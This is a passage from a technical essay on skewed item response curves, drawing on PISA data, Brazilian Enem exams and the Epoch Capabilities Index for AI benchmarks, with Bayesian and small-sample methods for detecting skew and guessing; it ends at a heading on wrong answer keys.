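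Robitzsch tested whether human test items are skewed on the conventional scale, using data from the 2009 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, with 500 pupils from each of 26 countries. He assumed that abilities are normally distributed and compared curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises misfit and extra parameters. The table shows the AIC of two skewed curves minus that of the logistic curve, when all items share one discrimination. A negative number means the skewed curve is better.

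| Subject | Negative log-log (positive skew) | Complementary log-log (negative skew) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −628 | +2,512 |
| Reading | +3,433 | +1,202 |
| Science | +1,165 | +937 |

If mathematics problems involve more steps, that would explain why the skew is positive in mathematics but not in reading. But harder items may simply be steeper, and a shared positive skew can imitate this because most pupils meet a hard item on the lower part of its curve, where positive skew makes it steep. In *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, Robitzsch (2022) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the 2PL estimates of difficulty and discrimination in the 2018 PISA mathematics test.

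Letting both discrimination and skew vary by item is a fairer test. Robitzsch did this with a logistic version of Molenaar's curve, in which the noise in performance depends on ability. It fit the 2009 data better than the 2PL, by 447 points of AIC in mathematics, 757 in reading and 514 in science. On the 2018 mathematics items, the skew parameter averaged 0.31, toward positive skew, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The items seem to vary a lot in skew, so a single skewed curve wouldn't describe them all well either.

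### When errors cancel

Even if every item is skewed, a symmetric curve will be too high at some abilities and too low at others. A respondent who takes many items meets errors of both kinds. Robitzsch derives an approximation for the bias that remains when the test is long and the errors are small. For a fitted 2PL it amounts to

bias(θ) ≈ Σ aᵢ(Pᵢ(θ) − Qᵢ(θ)) / Σ aᵢ²Qᵢ(θ)(1 − Qᵢ(θ))

where Pᵢ is the true curve of item i, Qᵢ is the fitted one and aᵢ is the fitted discrimination. The top line adds up how many more right answers the respondent gives than the fitted curves predict, with steeper items counting for more. The bottom line is the information in the test. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the top line, so what matters is which parts of the curves the respondent meets.

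In a hypothetical, very long test, all items have negative log-log curves with a = 1, and their difficulties are spread evenly from very low values up to that of the hardest item. The analyst treats each curve as a cumulative distribution and replaces it with the logistic curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. The fitted curve has a discrimination of 1.41 and stays within about 7 percentage points of the true one. Since all the fitted discriminations are equal, the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers. The table shows the estimate a respondent gets from the expected number of right answers, measured from the b of the hardest item.

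| True ability | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| −3 | −3.00 |
| −1 | −0.94 |
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.44 |

Ability estimates well inside the range of the test have almost no bias, because the errors in the fitted curves cancel. Above the hardest item they no longer cancel, because every item is on the upper tail of its curve. There, the true failure rate falls by a factor of 2.7 for each unit of ability, while the fitted curves predict a fall by a factor of 4.1. The analyst therefore underestimates gains in ability. For example, a real increase from 1 to 3 is estimated as a gain of 1.5 units instead of 2.

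Symmetric curves stretch the differences among the strongest respondents if the items are negatively skewed, and compress them if the skew is positive. For example, if the items have complementary log-log curves and the analyst matches them in the same way, a respondent one unit above the hardest item gets an estimate of about 1.98.

These numbers depend on how the analyst fits the curves. If the calibration panel contains many respondents whose ability is far above the difficulty of most items, the fitted curves will follow the upper tails more closely and the compression will shrink. More hard items would also help, since they would bring the strongest respondents back within the test's range. But benchmark makers often can't supply such items quickly enough, and the strongest models are the ones people most want to compare.

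Errors can also fail to cancel inside the range if skew is correlated with difficulty. If hard items involve many steps and easy items involve one, a strong respondent is measured mostly by items with skewed curves and a weak one mostly by items with symmetric curves. Their ability estimates then have different biases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the error.

### Rankings survive better than distances

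The estimates in the table are compressed, but they still rise with true ability, so they rank respondents correctly. Rankings are at risk mainly when two respondents have similar totals but succeed on different items, as in the two-item example, or when they took different tests. Claims about distances or rates of progress can be wrong even when the ranking is right, because a bend in the scale changes them directly.

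Testing organisations often link the tests for successive school grades so that all pupils are on one scale, a procedure called vertical scaling. Gains on these scales tend to shrink from one grade to the next, especially in mathematics and second-language learning, so older pupils seem to learn more slowly. Bolt and Liao show that fitting symmetric curves to positively skewed items can produce this apparent slowdown, and they consider it a likely cause. The direction agrees with the compression in the idealised test above. Older pupils may still really learn more slowly, since a real slowdown and a distorted scale can produce similar results.

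Bolt and Liao also discuss a case with negative skew. On verbal tests, researchers often find that an item's difficulty is correlated with how differently the item appears to work for two groups of equal ability. This finding has contributed to a long argument about unfairness in admissions tests. Bolt and Liao suspect that much of the correlation comes from guessing that improves with ability, which gives curves negative skew. When they allowed for such skew, the correlations disappeared.

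PISA 2009 is an example of how large these effects are in a well-run test. Robitzsch estimated the results of 26 countries under eleven different curves, on a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The table shows the difference between a country's lowest and highest mean across the eleven curves. It also shows the ratio of the variation across curves to the ordinary uncertainty from sampling pupils. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally large.

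| | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average range of a country's mean, in points | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Largest range, in points | 7.7 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Average ratio to sampling error: mean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Average ratio to sampling error: standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Average ratio to sampling error: 90th percentile | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The choice of curve has a small effect on country means, which move by less than 3% of a standard deviation on average. This figure overstates the effect of skew, because the eleven curves also differ in other ways, such as whether they allow for guessing. The spread of scores within a country and the position of its best pupils are more sensitive to the choice of curve. In mathematics, South Korea's standard deviation varied by 15.7 points depending on the curve.

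The 2018 study had similar results. It analysed the mathematics results of 45 countries in 162 ways, varying the curve and four other decisions, such as how to treat unanswered questions. Of the five decisions, the choice among three curves had the smallest effect on country means, with a standard deviation of 0.60 points. It had the second-largest effect on country standard deviations, at 1.48 points, after where in the test the items appeared.

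These results are mostly reassuring for averages over large groups whose abilities overlap heavily. They are less reassuring for AI leaderboards, which score individual models, often at the top of the scale, and whose readers care about the gaps between those models.

Robitzsch regards ability as a summary of the answers, and he thinks test designers, not a statistical model, should decide how much each item counts. He therefore doesn't conclude that PISA should adopt whichever curve fits best. On this view, a curve that fits badly can still define a good score. This is a reasonable defence of a ranking on a fixed test, but it is harder to apply to claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, which need units that mean the same thing at both ends of the scale.

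### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a prominent example of such a scale in AI, published by the research group Epoch AI to compare models that have taken different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a benchmark score rises roughly linearly with capability until it reaches a floor or a ceiling, and used a logistic curve to smooth the corners.

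According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index still uses the symmetric logistic curve. A model with capability C has an expected score of

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. The method estimates all three quantities together, then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Unlike an ordinary 2PL model, the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item, so each curve describes an average score across tasks. That curve can be skewed even if the curve for every task is symmetric, which makes skew more plausible for the ECI than for a test scored item by item. The ECI lets the slope differ between benchmarks but uses the same curve shape for all of them.

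The symmetry of the logistic curve also affects how much each benchmark influences a model's ability estimate. If two benchmarks have the same slope and noise, and one's difficulty is as far above the model's ability as the other's is below it, the logistic curve gives them equal influence. A positively skewed curve would give more influence to the harder one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes performance on harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. Under the logistic curve, this is true for a strong model, because the easy benchmarks are at their ceilings, but not in general.

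Ho and colleagues mention that the scale can be shifted or stretched without changing the predicted scores. These are the only two such changes as long as every benchmark has a logistic curve. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the scale depends mostly on this assumption. Under a logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% represents about the same gain in capability as one from 88% to 95%, and Lewis doubts that this holds for every benchmark. If the curves may have different shapes, the data determine only the order of the models.

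Lewis still thinks that using one shared curve is a fairly minor problem, since it would change individual gaps but not the broad picture. The index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. This supports the view that the order carries most of the information, but it can't show that the distances are right, because an unevenly stretched version of the index could correlate just as strongly with rank.

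Lewis also reports that Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The two explained the scores about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. This is evidence that the data give little basis for choosing one S-shaped curve over another. But both curves are symmetric, so the comparison doesn't test for skew. Testing for skew would require refitting the index with skewed curves and seeing which conclusions change.

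The conclusion about speed is the most vulnerable to such a test. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The best non-reasoning models ranged from about 126 to 138 on the index, and the best reasoning models from about 137 to 162. The scale would explain the whole difference in speed only if a point in the upper range represented 43% as much progress as a point in the lower range.

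That would be a severe bend. In the idealised test, distortion of this size appeared only with negative skew, and only for respondents beyond the hardest item. Positive skew would have made an acceleration look smaller. The ECI also includes benchmarks that are still hard for the best models, so the curve's shape alone is unlikely to have created the whole acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found an acceleration in several other measures, although Lewis suspects that the newer tests behind some of these measures share a bias towards what reasoning models do well.

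The size of the acceleration is less certain. Ho and colleagues looked for a doubling of speed and found a factor of 1.95, with a break in April 2024. Even a slight bend in the scale could move that estimate above 2. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

Forecasts for hard benchmarks depend even more on the curve's shape. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the value Epoch AI gives for the original ARC-AGI puzzles. If the curve is logistic, reaching 50% takes another 18.5 ECI points. The table compares this distance with the distances for two skewed curves that rise from 5% to 95% over the same number of points as the logistic curve, and converts each distance into time at 14 points a year.

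| Shape of the benchmark's curve | ECI points from 2% to 50% | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive skew (negative log-log) | 11.9 | 10 months |
| Symmetric (logistic) | 18.5 | 16 months |
| Negative skew (complementary log-log) | 24.4 | 21 months |

In practice Epoch AI also has to estimate the slope, which adds uncertainty. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. Positive skew would also lead to overestimates. The problem is just as serious at the top of the curve, for anyone who wants to know when a model will succeed 99% of the time.

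## Deciding item by item whether a curve is skewed

To correct for skew, an analyst first has to find out which items are skewed and in which direction. Human tests seem to mix symmetric items with items skewed in either direction, so one curve shape won't fit every item. Fitting every combination of shapes and keeping the best is impractical for all but short tests, because with three options per item (symmetric, negative or positive skew), a test of I items has 3^I combinations, or about 7 × 10^23 for 50 items. Giving every item its own free skewness parameter avoids the search, but it gives even symmetric items an extra parameter that is hard to estimate.

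Gonçalves, Venturelli and Loschi offer a way around this in *Flexible Bayesian modelling in dichotomous item response theory*. Their method estimates whether each item's curve is skewed in the same analysis as everything else. Venturelli (2015) began the work in a dissertation, *A Bayesian Skew Mixture Item Response Model*.

### A prior with a spike at zero

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst assigns a probability to every possibility before seeing the data (the prior), then uses the data to update it (the posterior). Here each item has a skewness γ, and its prior has three parts. One is a point mass, which puts probability on the single value γ = 0, where the item's curve is symmetric. The other two spread probability from −0.995 to 0 for negative skew and from 0 to 0.995 for positive skew.

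The point mass is necessary because a purely continuous prior assigns zero probability to every exact value. With such a prior, an analyst could conclude that γ is small but not that the item is exactly symmetric.

The analysis gives each item three posterior probabilities, for example 20% symmetric, 80% positively skewed and almost 0% negatively skewed. The analyst can assign the item to its most probable category or average the three curves, weighted by these probabilities.

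The prior probabilities of the three statuses come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. It has three settings, α₀ for symmetric, α₁ for negative and α₂ for positive. Averaging over the distribution gives a prior probability of symmetry of

α₀ / (α₀ + α₁ + α₂)

Gonçalves and colleagues tried three priors. The table shows what each amounts to.

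| Settings (α₀, α₁, α₂) | Prior probability of symmetry | Evidence needed for positive skew to overtake symmetry | Skewed items expected among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1/3 | any factor above 1 | 33 |
| 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 | 5/7 | a factor of 5 | 14 |
| 0.1, 0.01, 0.01 | 5/6 | a factor of 10 | 8 |

A factor of 10 means the answers are ten times as probable under positive skew, averaged over its possible sizes, as under symmetry. The paper recommends the last prior because the aim is to add skew only where that improves the fit substantially.

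The paper also explains why the settings are so small. With settings of 1, 1 and 1, the posterior average of each proportion has to lie between 0.25 and 0.5, however strong the evidence. With 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it can lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.98. But the settings affect the posterior probability of an item's status only through their ratios, which reflect how probable the analyst considers symmetry beforehand. An analyst who looks at the status itself would therefore reach the same conclusion about every item with either set of settings.

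Each item has its own proportions, so finding skew in 30 items doesn't make skew more likely in the next one. The paper mentions a variant in which all negatively skewed items share one value of γ and all positively skewed items share another. This could help when individual items provide little information.

### Keeping difficulty and discrimination comparable

The method uses a modified version of the skew-probit curve. In the original, changing the skew also moves the underlying bell curve and changes its width. At a skewness of 0.9, with a = 1 and b = 0, the bell curve's mean moves from 0 to 0.79 and its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.62. The item becomes harder and steeper even though a and b stay the same, much as an LPE item does when its exponent grows.

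The centred skew-normal curve removes this side effect by subtracting the bell's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

P(θ) = F( a(θ − b); γ )

Here F(·; γ) is the cumulative distribution function of a skew-normal variable with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and skewness γ. The density underlying an item's curve has mean b and standard deviation 1/a for every γ, so a and b mean the same thing for symmetric and skewed items. The table shows the probability of success for a = 1 and b = 0.

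| Ability θ | γ = 0 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.2% |

Centring keeps the mean in place but not the 50% point, so b is no longer exactly the ability at which a respondent succeeds half the time.

We can put the LPE on the same scale by treating its curve as a cumulative distribution and calculating its skewness. The skewness is 0.58 for an item with two equal steps (ξ = 2) and 0.92 for one with five. It approaches 1.14, the skewness of the negative log-log curve, as the number of steps grows. This limit is slightly above the maximum for a skew-normal curve.

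### How the sampler switches an item's status

The posterior is too complicated to calculate directly, so Gonçalves and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws a long series of random values whose frequencies approximate the posterior. Each round goes as follows:

1. For each item, the sampler proposes a status at random from the prior. Under the recommended prior, it proposes symmetry five times out of six.
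2. It compares the probability of all the answers to that item under the proposed skewness with their probability under the current one. If the proposal makes the answers more probable, the sampler accepts it. If it makes them, say, a quarter as probable, the sampler accepts it 25% of the time.
3. If the item is now skewed, the sampler nudges γ up or down within the same sign and accepts or rejects the change by a similar rule.
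4. It updates the item's a and b together, then the respondents' abilities, and finally the guessing floors if the model has them.

The sampler stores one negative and one positive value of γ for each item, even while the item is symmetric. When it proposes switching the item to negative or positive skew, it uses the stored value for that side. The posterior probability that an item is positively skewed is the share of rounds in which it has that status.

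Centring and the point mass also make the computation faster. Gonçalves and colleagues compared their sampler with one for the original skew-probit on a simulated test with 40 items, 28 of them skewed, and 10,000 respondents. Successive draws resemble each other, so thousands of them may carry no more information than a few independent draws. For the difficulties of the symmetric items, 49,000 draws from the new sampler carried as much information as 822 independent draws on average, while 80,000 from the old one carried as much as 24. Per independent draw, the new sampler was 54 times as fast for these difficulties and about twice as fast for those of the skewed items. Despite its longer run, the old model had 32 item parameters that failed a convergence test, compared with one for the new model.

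### What the method can detect

The paper has two versions, which use different simulations and exam data. The later version's abstract matches that of the article published in 2023. Both versions simulate a test in which every item is symmetric. The table shows the share of these items that the method correctly classified as symmetric under each prior.

| Respondents | Version | Prior 1/3 | Prior 5/7 | Prior 5/6 |
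|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Earlier | 50% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | Later | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000 | Earlier | 52.5% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | Later | 65% | 95% | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | Earlier | 82.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 | Later | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The earlier version describes a 50-item test and the later one a 40-item test. The figure of 50 is probably a mistake, because most of the earlier percentages are impossible for a single 50-item test (97.5% of 50 is 48.75 items), while all of them give whole numbers of items out of 40.

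With a prior probability of 1/3, the method wrongly flags 35% to 50% of symmetric items as skewed when there are 1,000 or 3,000 respondents. The other two priors are more cautious and nearly always avoid this error, but they make skewed items harder to detect. In a second simulated test, all the items were skewed in the earlier version and 27 of 40 were in the later one. In both versions, the method with the cautious priors classified most items with a skewness below 0.4 as symmetric and detected most of those above 0.6. The later version adds a run with 500 respondents, in which the method detected only very strong skew.

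Gonçalves and colleagues consider skew below 0.4 insignificant and accept not detecting it. That is reasonable for most purposes, since a curve with γ = 0.4 never differs from the symmetric one by more than about 3 percentage points. It is less reasonable for respondents near the ceiling. Three units above b, a respondent fails 0.44% of the time with γ = 0.4, more than three times the 0.13% failure rate with γ = 0.

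The method would also miss the skew in many items with few steps. Two equal steps give a skewness of 0.58, just below the level at which the method becomes reliable. If one step is much harder than the other, so that the effective exponent is 1.5, the skewness is only 0.38. An item classified as "symmetric" may therefore still have two steps.

A rough calculation shows why so many respondents are needed. It assumes an item with a = 1 and b = 0, abilities drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an analyst who knows each respondent's ability exactly. If γ = 0.9, the answers of 100 respondents are typically only about twice as probable under the true curve as under the best symmetric one. With 500 respondents the factor is about 25, and with 1,000 it is several hundred. If γ = 0.4, the factor is about 2.4 with 1,000 respondents and 14 with 3,000. Under the recommended prior, the analyst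 needs a factor of 10, and in practice must also estimate the abilities, which weakens the evidence.

### One exam, two opposite results

Gonçalves and colleagues applied the method to Enem, a national exam for Brazilian students finishing high school, which many universities use for admission. They analysed the 2017 mathematics exam in the earlier version of the paper and the 2017 languages exam in the later version.

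| | Mathematics (earlier version) | Languages (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Items | 44 | 40 |
| Symmetric | 10 | 13 |
| Negative skew | 20 | 2 |
| Positive skew | 14 | 25 |

Most items were classified with high confidence. In mathematics, all 20 negative items had a posterior probability of 1, and their skewness estimates ranged from −0.62 to −0.96. In languages, 22 of the 25 positive items had a probability above 0.95. The later version's closing remarks still mention "a majority of negatively asymmetric items", but this phrase is left over from the earlier version, since the later version's data show the reverse.

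These results fit poorly with the theory that steps cause skew, under which positive skew should be more common in mathematics than in languages. That seemed to be the case in PISA 2009, but the Brazilian data show the reverse. The paper treats skewness of either sign as an indicator of complexity, but a conjunctive process can explain only positive skew.

The negative skew in mathematics may partly be an artefact of how Gonçalves and colleagues handled guessing. The method can include a guessing floor c, but estimating c and γ together takes a lot of data. In the mathematics analysis, they therefore estimated the floors with a symmetric model and fixed them at those values before looking for skew.

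Suppose an item is symmetric with a true floor of 0.20, but the analyst fixes the floor at 0.15. Weak students then succeed more often than a floor of 0.15 allows. The curve can fit this only by starting to rise very early and very slowly, which is negative skew. If we subtract the assumed floor and rescale the rest to run up to 100%, the climb from 10% to 50% spans 1.23 times as much of the ability scale as the climb from 50% to 90%. A centred curve with γ = −0.4 has about the same imbalance. If the assumed floor is 0.12, the ratio is 1.63, close to that of a curve with γ = −0.9.

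Setting the floor 5 to 8 percentage points too low is enough to produce mild to strong negative skew, and setting it too high has the opposite effect.

A symmetric model can easily set an item's floor too low. If the item's curve nears the ceiling slowly, the symmetric fit has to flatten both ends. The flattened lower end predicts too many successes among weak students, and the fit lowers the floor to compensate. Holding the floor at that value when estimating γ later would push the estimate towards negative skew, even though the item's true skew is positive.

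Fixed floors probably don't explain all the skew, though. The five hardest of the 34 skewed items were all negatively skewed, and floors are easiest to estimate on hard items because so many students are near them. With 30,000 students, errors of 8 points in the floors of those items would be surprising. Errors that large are more plausible on easy items, where few students are near the floor.

Another possible cause is the assumption that abilities follow a normal distribution. If mathematics ability in Brazil has a long upper tail, this assumption squeezes the strongest students together on the scale. Curves that were symmetric on the original scale would then approach the ceiling abruptly, which is again negative skew. This could explain the hardest items, but it would skew items in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why 14 others have positive skew.

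The languages analysis doesn't settle the question, because it changed both the subject and the treatment of guessing. The later version reports uncertainty intervals for the floors, which suggests that they were estimated together with the skew. Repeating the mathematics analysis with the floors and skew estimated together would show how much of the negative skew remains.

In languages, the skewed model had a deviance information criterion of 886,090, compared with 918,760 for the symmetric one. The difference favors the skewed model, but it may be too large for skew alone to explain. It is 0.041 per answer, while replacing the best symmetric curve with a true curve of γ = 0.9 should improve the fit by only about 0.013 per answer on an average item. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the symmetric model in this comparison had guessing floors. If it had none, some of the improvement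 comes from accounting for guessing.

### When the data cannot determine the exponent

The LPE model's exponent is easier to interpret than γ, but the model has a problem with identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different probabilities for the answers. If two sets of values imply the same probabilities, we can't tell them apart, however much data we have.

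For example, three items in the LPE might consist of identical steps and have exponents of 1, 2 and 4. A respondent with an 81% chance at each step solves them 81%, 66% and 43% of the time. Doubling the exponents to 2, 4 and 8 and raising the respondent's chance at each step to 90% leaves all three probabilities unchanged. An analyst can adjust every respondent's ability in this way, so the answers determine only the ratios between the exponents.

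In a fixed-effects model, each respondent's ability is a separate unknown, and the analyst assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed. González, Bazán Guzmán and Curi (2025), in *Identifiability analysis of the fixed-effects one-parameter logistic positive exponent model*, show that a large class of such models, including the LPE, is not identifiable without further restrictions. They find that a simpler version, built on a logistic model in which items differ in difficulty but not in discrimination, isn't identifiable either. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (2014) proves a similar result for the ordinary logistic curve with a guessing floor.

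Most applications avoid these results by assuming a distribution of abilities, usually a normal one. In the example, doubling the exponents replaces every step probability with its square root, which changes the shape of the ability distribution. If the analyst assumes a normal distribution, at most one of the two versions can be right, but part of the evidence about the exponents then comes from that assumption. The assumption is easier to defend for 30,000 students drawn at random than for a collection of AI models.

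If the exponent is known in advance, as in pass@k scoring, the ambiguity in the example disappears.

### Separate parameters for the two ends

Another approach bends each end of the logistic curve separately. It uses a family of curves that the statistician Stukel proposed in 1988, with one parameter for the upper half and one for the lower. Writing x for a(θ − b), the log-odds of success above b are

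- (exp(α₁x) − 1) / α₁ if α₁ is positive
- x if α₁ is zero
- −ln(1 − α₁x) / α₁ if α₁ is negative

At x = 2, a logistic curve gives an 88% chance of success. Setting α₁ to 0.5 raises the chance to 97%, and setting it to −0.5 lowers it to 80%. A second parameter, α₂, shapes the lower half of the curve in the same way, with a positive value bringing the curve to zero faster. The curve is symmetric if α₁ = α₂ and positively skewed if α₁ is smaller than α₂.

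This family can describe items that are unusual at only one end, but each item now has four parameters. Robitzsch (2023), in *Regularized Generalized Logistic Item Response Model*, tries to stabilise them with a penalty. He subtracts from the measure of fit

λ × (the sum of squared differences between the items' α₁ values, plus the same for α₂)

where λ sets how strong the penalty is. A large λ forces all items towards the same shape. That shape can be skewed, so unlike the point mass at zero, this penalty doesn't favour symmetry. It helps when most items in a test are skewed in a similar way, and it never labels any single item as symmetric.

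Robitzsch simulated 20-item tests with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 respondents. Even without a penalty, the flexible model recovered the true curves better than a 2PL at every sample size. A fixed penalty of λ = 1 improved recovery further. It also worked better than choosing λ by cross-validation (fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest), which gave penalties that were too weak.

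The individual parameters were much less reliable than the curves, and they could still vary noticeably with 4,000 respondents. The same problem appeared in real data when Robitzsch fitted the unpenalised model to the PISA 2006 reading test, with α₁ and α₂ limited to between −1 and 1. In Germany, 10 of the 28 items had at least one of these parameters at 0.95 or more in absolute value. Estimates so close to the limits often mean that the data can't determine a parameter well. An analyst can therefore estimate an item's curve well and still know little about its tails.

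When all items in a country shared one α₁ and one α₂, the averages across ten countries were −0.08 and 0.21. This is mild positive skew, in the same direction as in the Brazilian languages exam.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration and analysis of a generalized one-parameter item response model*, fit the same family with Bayesian methods but without the discrimination parameter. With 1,000 respondents and 20 items, their estimates of the two shape parameters were typically off by about 0.3, while the true values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The estimates therefore give some information about an item's shape, but not enough to classify most items.

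Their simulations also show that flexible curves can easily mislead. When the true model was the Rasch model, in which all items have the same symmetric curve apart from difficulty, a criterion based on predicting left-out answers still selected the flexible model in 15 of 50 data sets. When the true model had a guessing floor, the same criterion selected the correct model in all 50, while the deviance information criterion selected the flexible model in 12. Wang and colleagues recommend using other criteria instead of the deviance information criterion, which is another reason for caution about the comparison in the Brazilian languages exam.

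The flexible model could compete with the guessing model because a lower tail that rises slowly looks much like a floor. With α₂ = −1, the curve closely resembles one with a floor of 0.2 over the ability range of most respondents.

### With only a hundred respondents

Calibration panels of AI models usually have tens or hundreds of members, far fewer than these methods need. In *Bayesian Model Averaging of (a)symmetric IRT Models in Small Samples*, Setti and Feuerstahler study tests with 100 and 250 respondents. They combine a few curves with fixed skew instead of estimating each item's skew.

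In their example, they fit six models to the answers of 150 people on a 35-item test of logical reasoning. The models use the logistic, complementary log-log and negative log-log curves, each with and without a separate discrimination for every item. They weight each model according to how well it predicts answers it wasn't fitted to, and the final curve is the weighted average. For example, if the logistic model has a weight of 0.6 and predicts a 20% chance of success, and the negative log-log model has a weight of 0.4 and predicts 10%, the combined prediction is 16%.

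The analyst can give each model one weight for the whole test or a separate weight for each item. Item weights let one item have mostly positive skew and another have none.

The models may stretch the ability scale differently, so θ = 1 in one model need not correspond to θ = 1 in another. One option Setti and Feuerstahler test is to match respondents by their percentile in each model's ability distribution and average the models' predictions for someone at, say, the 90th percentile.

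The simulated tests had 10 or 20 items, and most of the curves used to generate them matched none of the candidate models exactly. Averaging the models with item weights recovered the curves best, followed by averaging with test weights. Both did better than choosing the single best model or smoothing the data without a model. An evaluator who only wants to estimate a new respondent's ability may need nothing more than a good average curve, even without knowing which component is right.

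It is much harder to say whether a particular item is skewed. Suppose 100 AI models have answered an item with strong positive skew. Their answers would typically be about twice as probable under positive skew as under symmetry. Ignoring negative skew, the prior that Gonçalves and colleagues recommend would still leave symmetry five times as probable as positive skew. An evaluator who used their method on a panel of 100 models would probably find nearly all items symmetric, mainly because the prior favours symmetry.

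## Guessing, wrong answer keys and mixed skills that look like skewness

An item's curve can be lopsided even if the item has only one step and one route to the answer. Guessing can lift the bottom of the curve, and wrong answer keys can pull down the top. The curve can also bend because the test mixes several skills, or because the item works differently for different groups of respondents. An analyst who looks only at right and wrong answers to one item can mistake any of these effects for skew, but can often tell them apart by using other data.

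### Lucky guesses and educated guesses

The 3PL assumes that everyone who doesn't know the answer to an item has the same chance of guessing it. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* points out that this is often wrong for people. Weak test-takers can do worse than chance because they misjudge the options, while strong ones can do better.

The table shows the effect for an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. The second column gives the probability that a respondent knows the answer. Respondents who don't know it guess. In the third column, a guess succeeds 25% of the time. In the fourth, the success rate rises with ability, from 12% at θ = −2 to 62% at θ = 3.

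| Ability θ | Knows the answer | Success with fixed guessing | Success with guessing that improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1% | 26% | 13% |
| −1 | 5% | 29% | 22% |
| 0 | 18% | 39% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| 2 | 82% | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% | 98% |

The two curves differ by less than 7 percentage points at θ = −1 and above. At θ = −2 the gap is 13 points, but with 50 respondents at that ability, this is only about twice the sampling error. An evaluator can therefore separate the two kinds of guessing only with many respondents who are far too weak for the item.

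Asking the same question without answer options tests more directly whether guessing matters, because it should remove skew caused by guessing but not skew caused by the steps of the problem.

On human tests, the evidence favours guessing that depends on ability. Lee and Bolt (2018), in *An Alternative to the 3PL*, compared the 3PL with Molenaar's skewed model, in which noise in performance varies with ability. Molenaar's model fitted real test data more closely, and they also consider it more plausible psychologically. Liao and Bolt (2021), in *Item Characteristic Curve Asymmetry*, extended the comparison to the 4PL. In mathematics tests, an item's guessing floor and upper limit were often related, which suggests that both reflect a single property, the item's complexity. A skewed curve with three parameters fitted several standardised mathematics tests better than the four-parameter 4PL.

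When people differ in how well they guess, fitting one guessing constant per item also distorts that constant, which is the floor of the item's curve. *Modeling person guessing as a random effect* simulated this case and found that the 3PL systematically set the floors too low. A floor that is too low can create negative skew, which may have happened with the fixed floors in the Brazilian mathematics exam.

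Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, studied guessing in 189 language models on 31,554 multiple-choice items. They recorded how much probability each model gave to every option, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In their statistical model, a language model that finds an item too hard increasingly falls back on habits, such as favouring option A. The weight of these habits is

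G = 1 / (1 + exp(−w + κ(θ − b)))

where w and κ are the same for all models and items. Removing this fallback barely worsened predictions of which held-out answers would be right. The log loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 0.354 to 0.357. For comparison, adding a fixed floor to each item's 2PL curve lowered it from 0.391 to 0.384.

Guessing may still depend on ability, because the statistical model also lets each wrong option become more or less tempting as ability rises, which covers much of what we would call educated guessing. Fei and colleagues could rank AI models almost as well from their wrong answers alone as from all the data, with a rank correlation of 0.94. If models picked at random when they didn't know an answer, their choice among the wrong options would be unrelated to their ability.

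Tempting wrong options can themselves cause skew. Fei and colleagues build on the nominal response model, which Bock proposed in 1972. It makes the probability of choosing option k proportional to exp(aₖθ + cₖ), so the log-odds of a right answer are

a_right θ + c_right − ln( Σ exp(aₖθ + cₖ) )

with the sum running over the wrong options. For weak respondents, the wrong options with the lowest slopes dominate the sum, and the log-odds rise quickly with ability. For strong respondents, the most sophisticated wrong option dominates, and the log-odds rise slowly. If the wrong options differ in slope, the result is always positive skew.

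Suppose the right option has a slope of 1, a silly option −1 and a plausible one 0.5, with all cₖ equal to zero. The probability of success then rises from 1% to 50% over 2.9 units of ability but needs another 8.5 to reach 99%. The curve is strongly skewed even though the question may have only one step. An evaluator can recognise this cause by checking which wrong options strong models choose, since nearly all their errors will fall on the plausible one.

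### When the answer key is wrong

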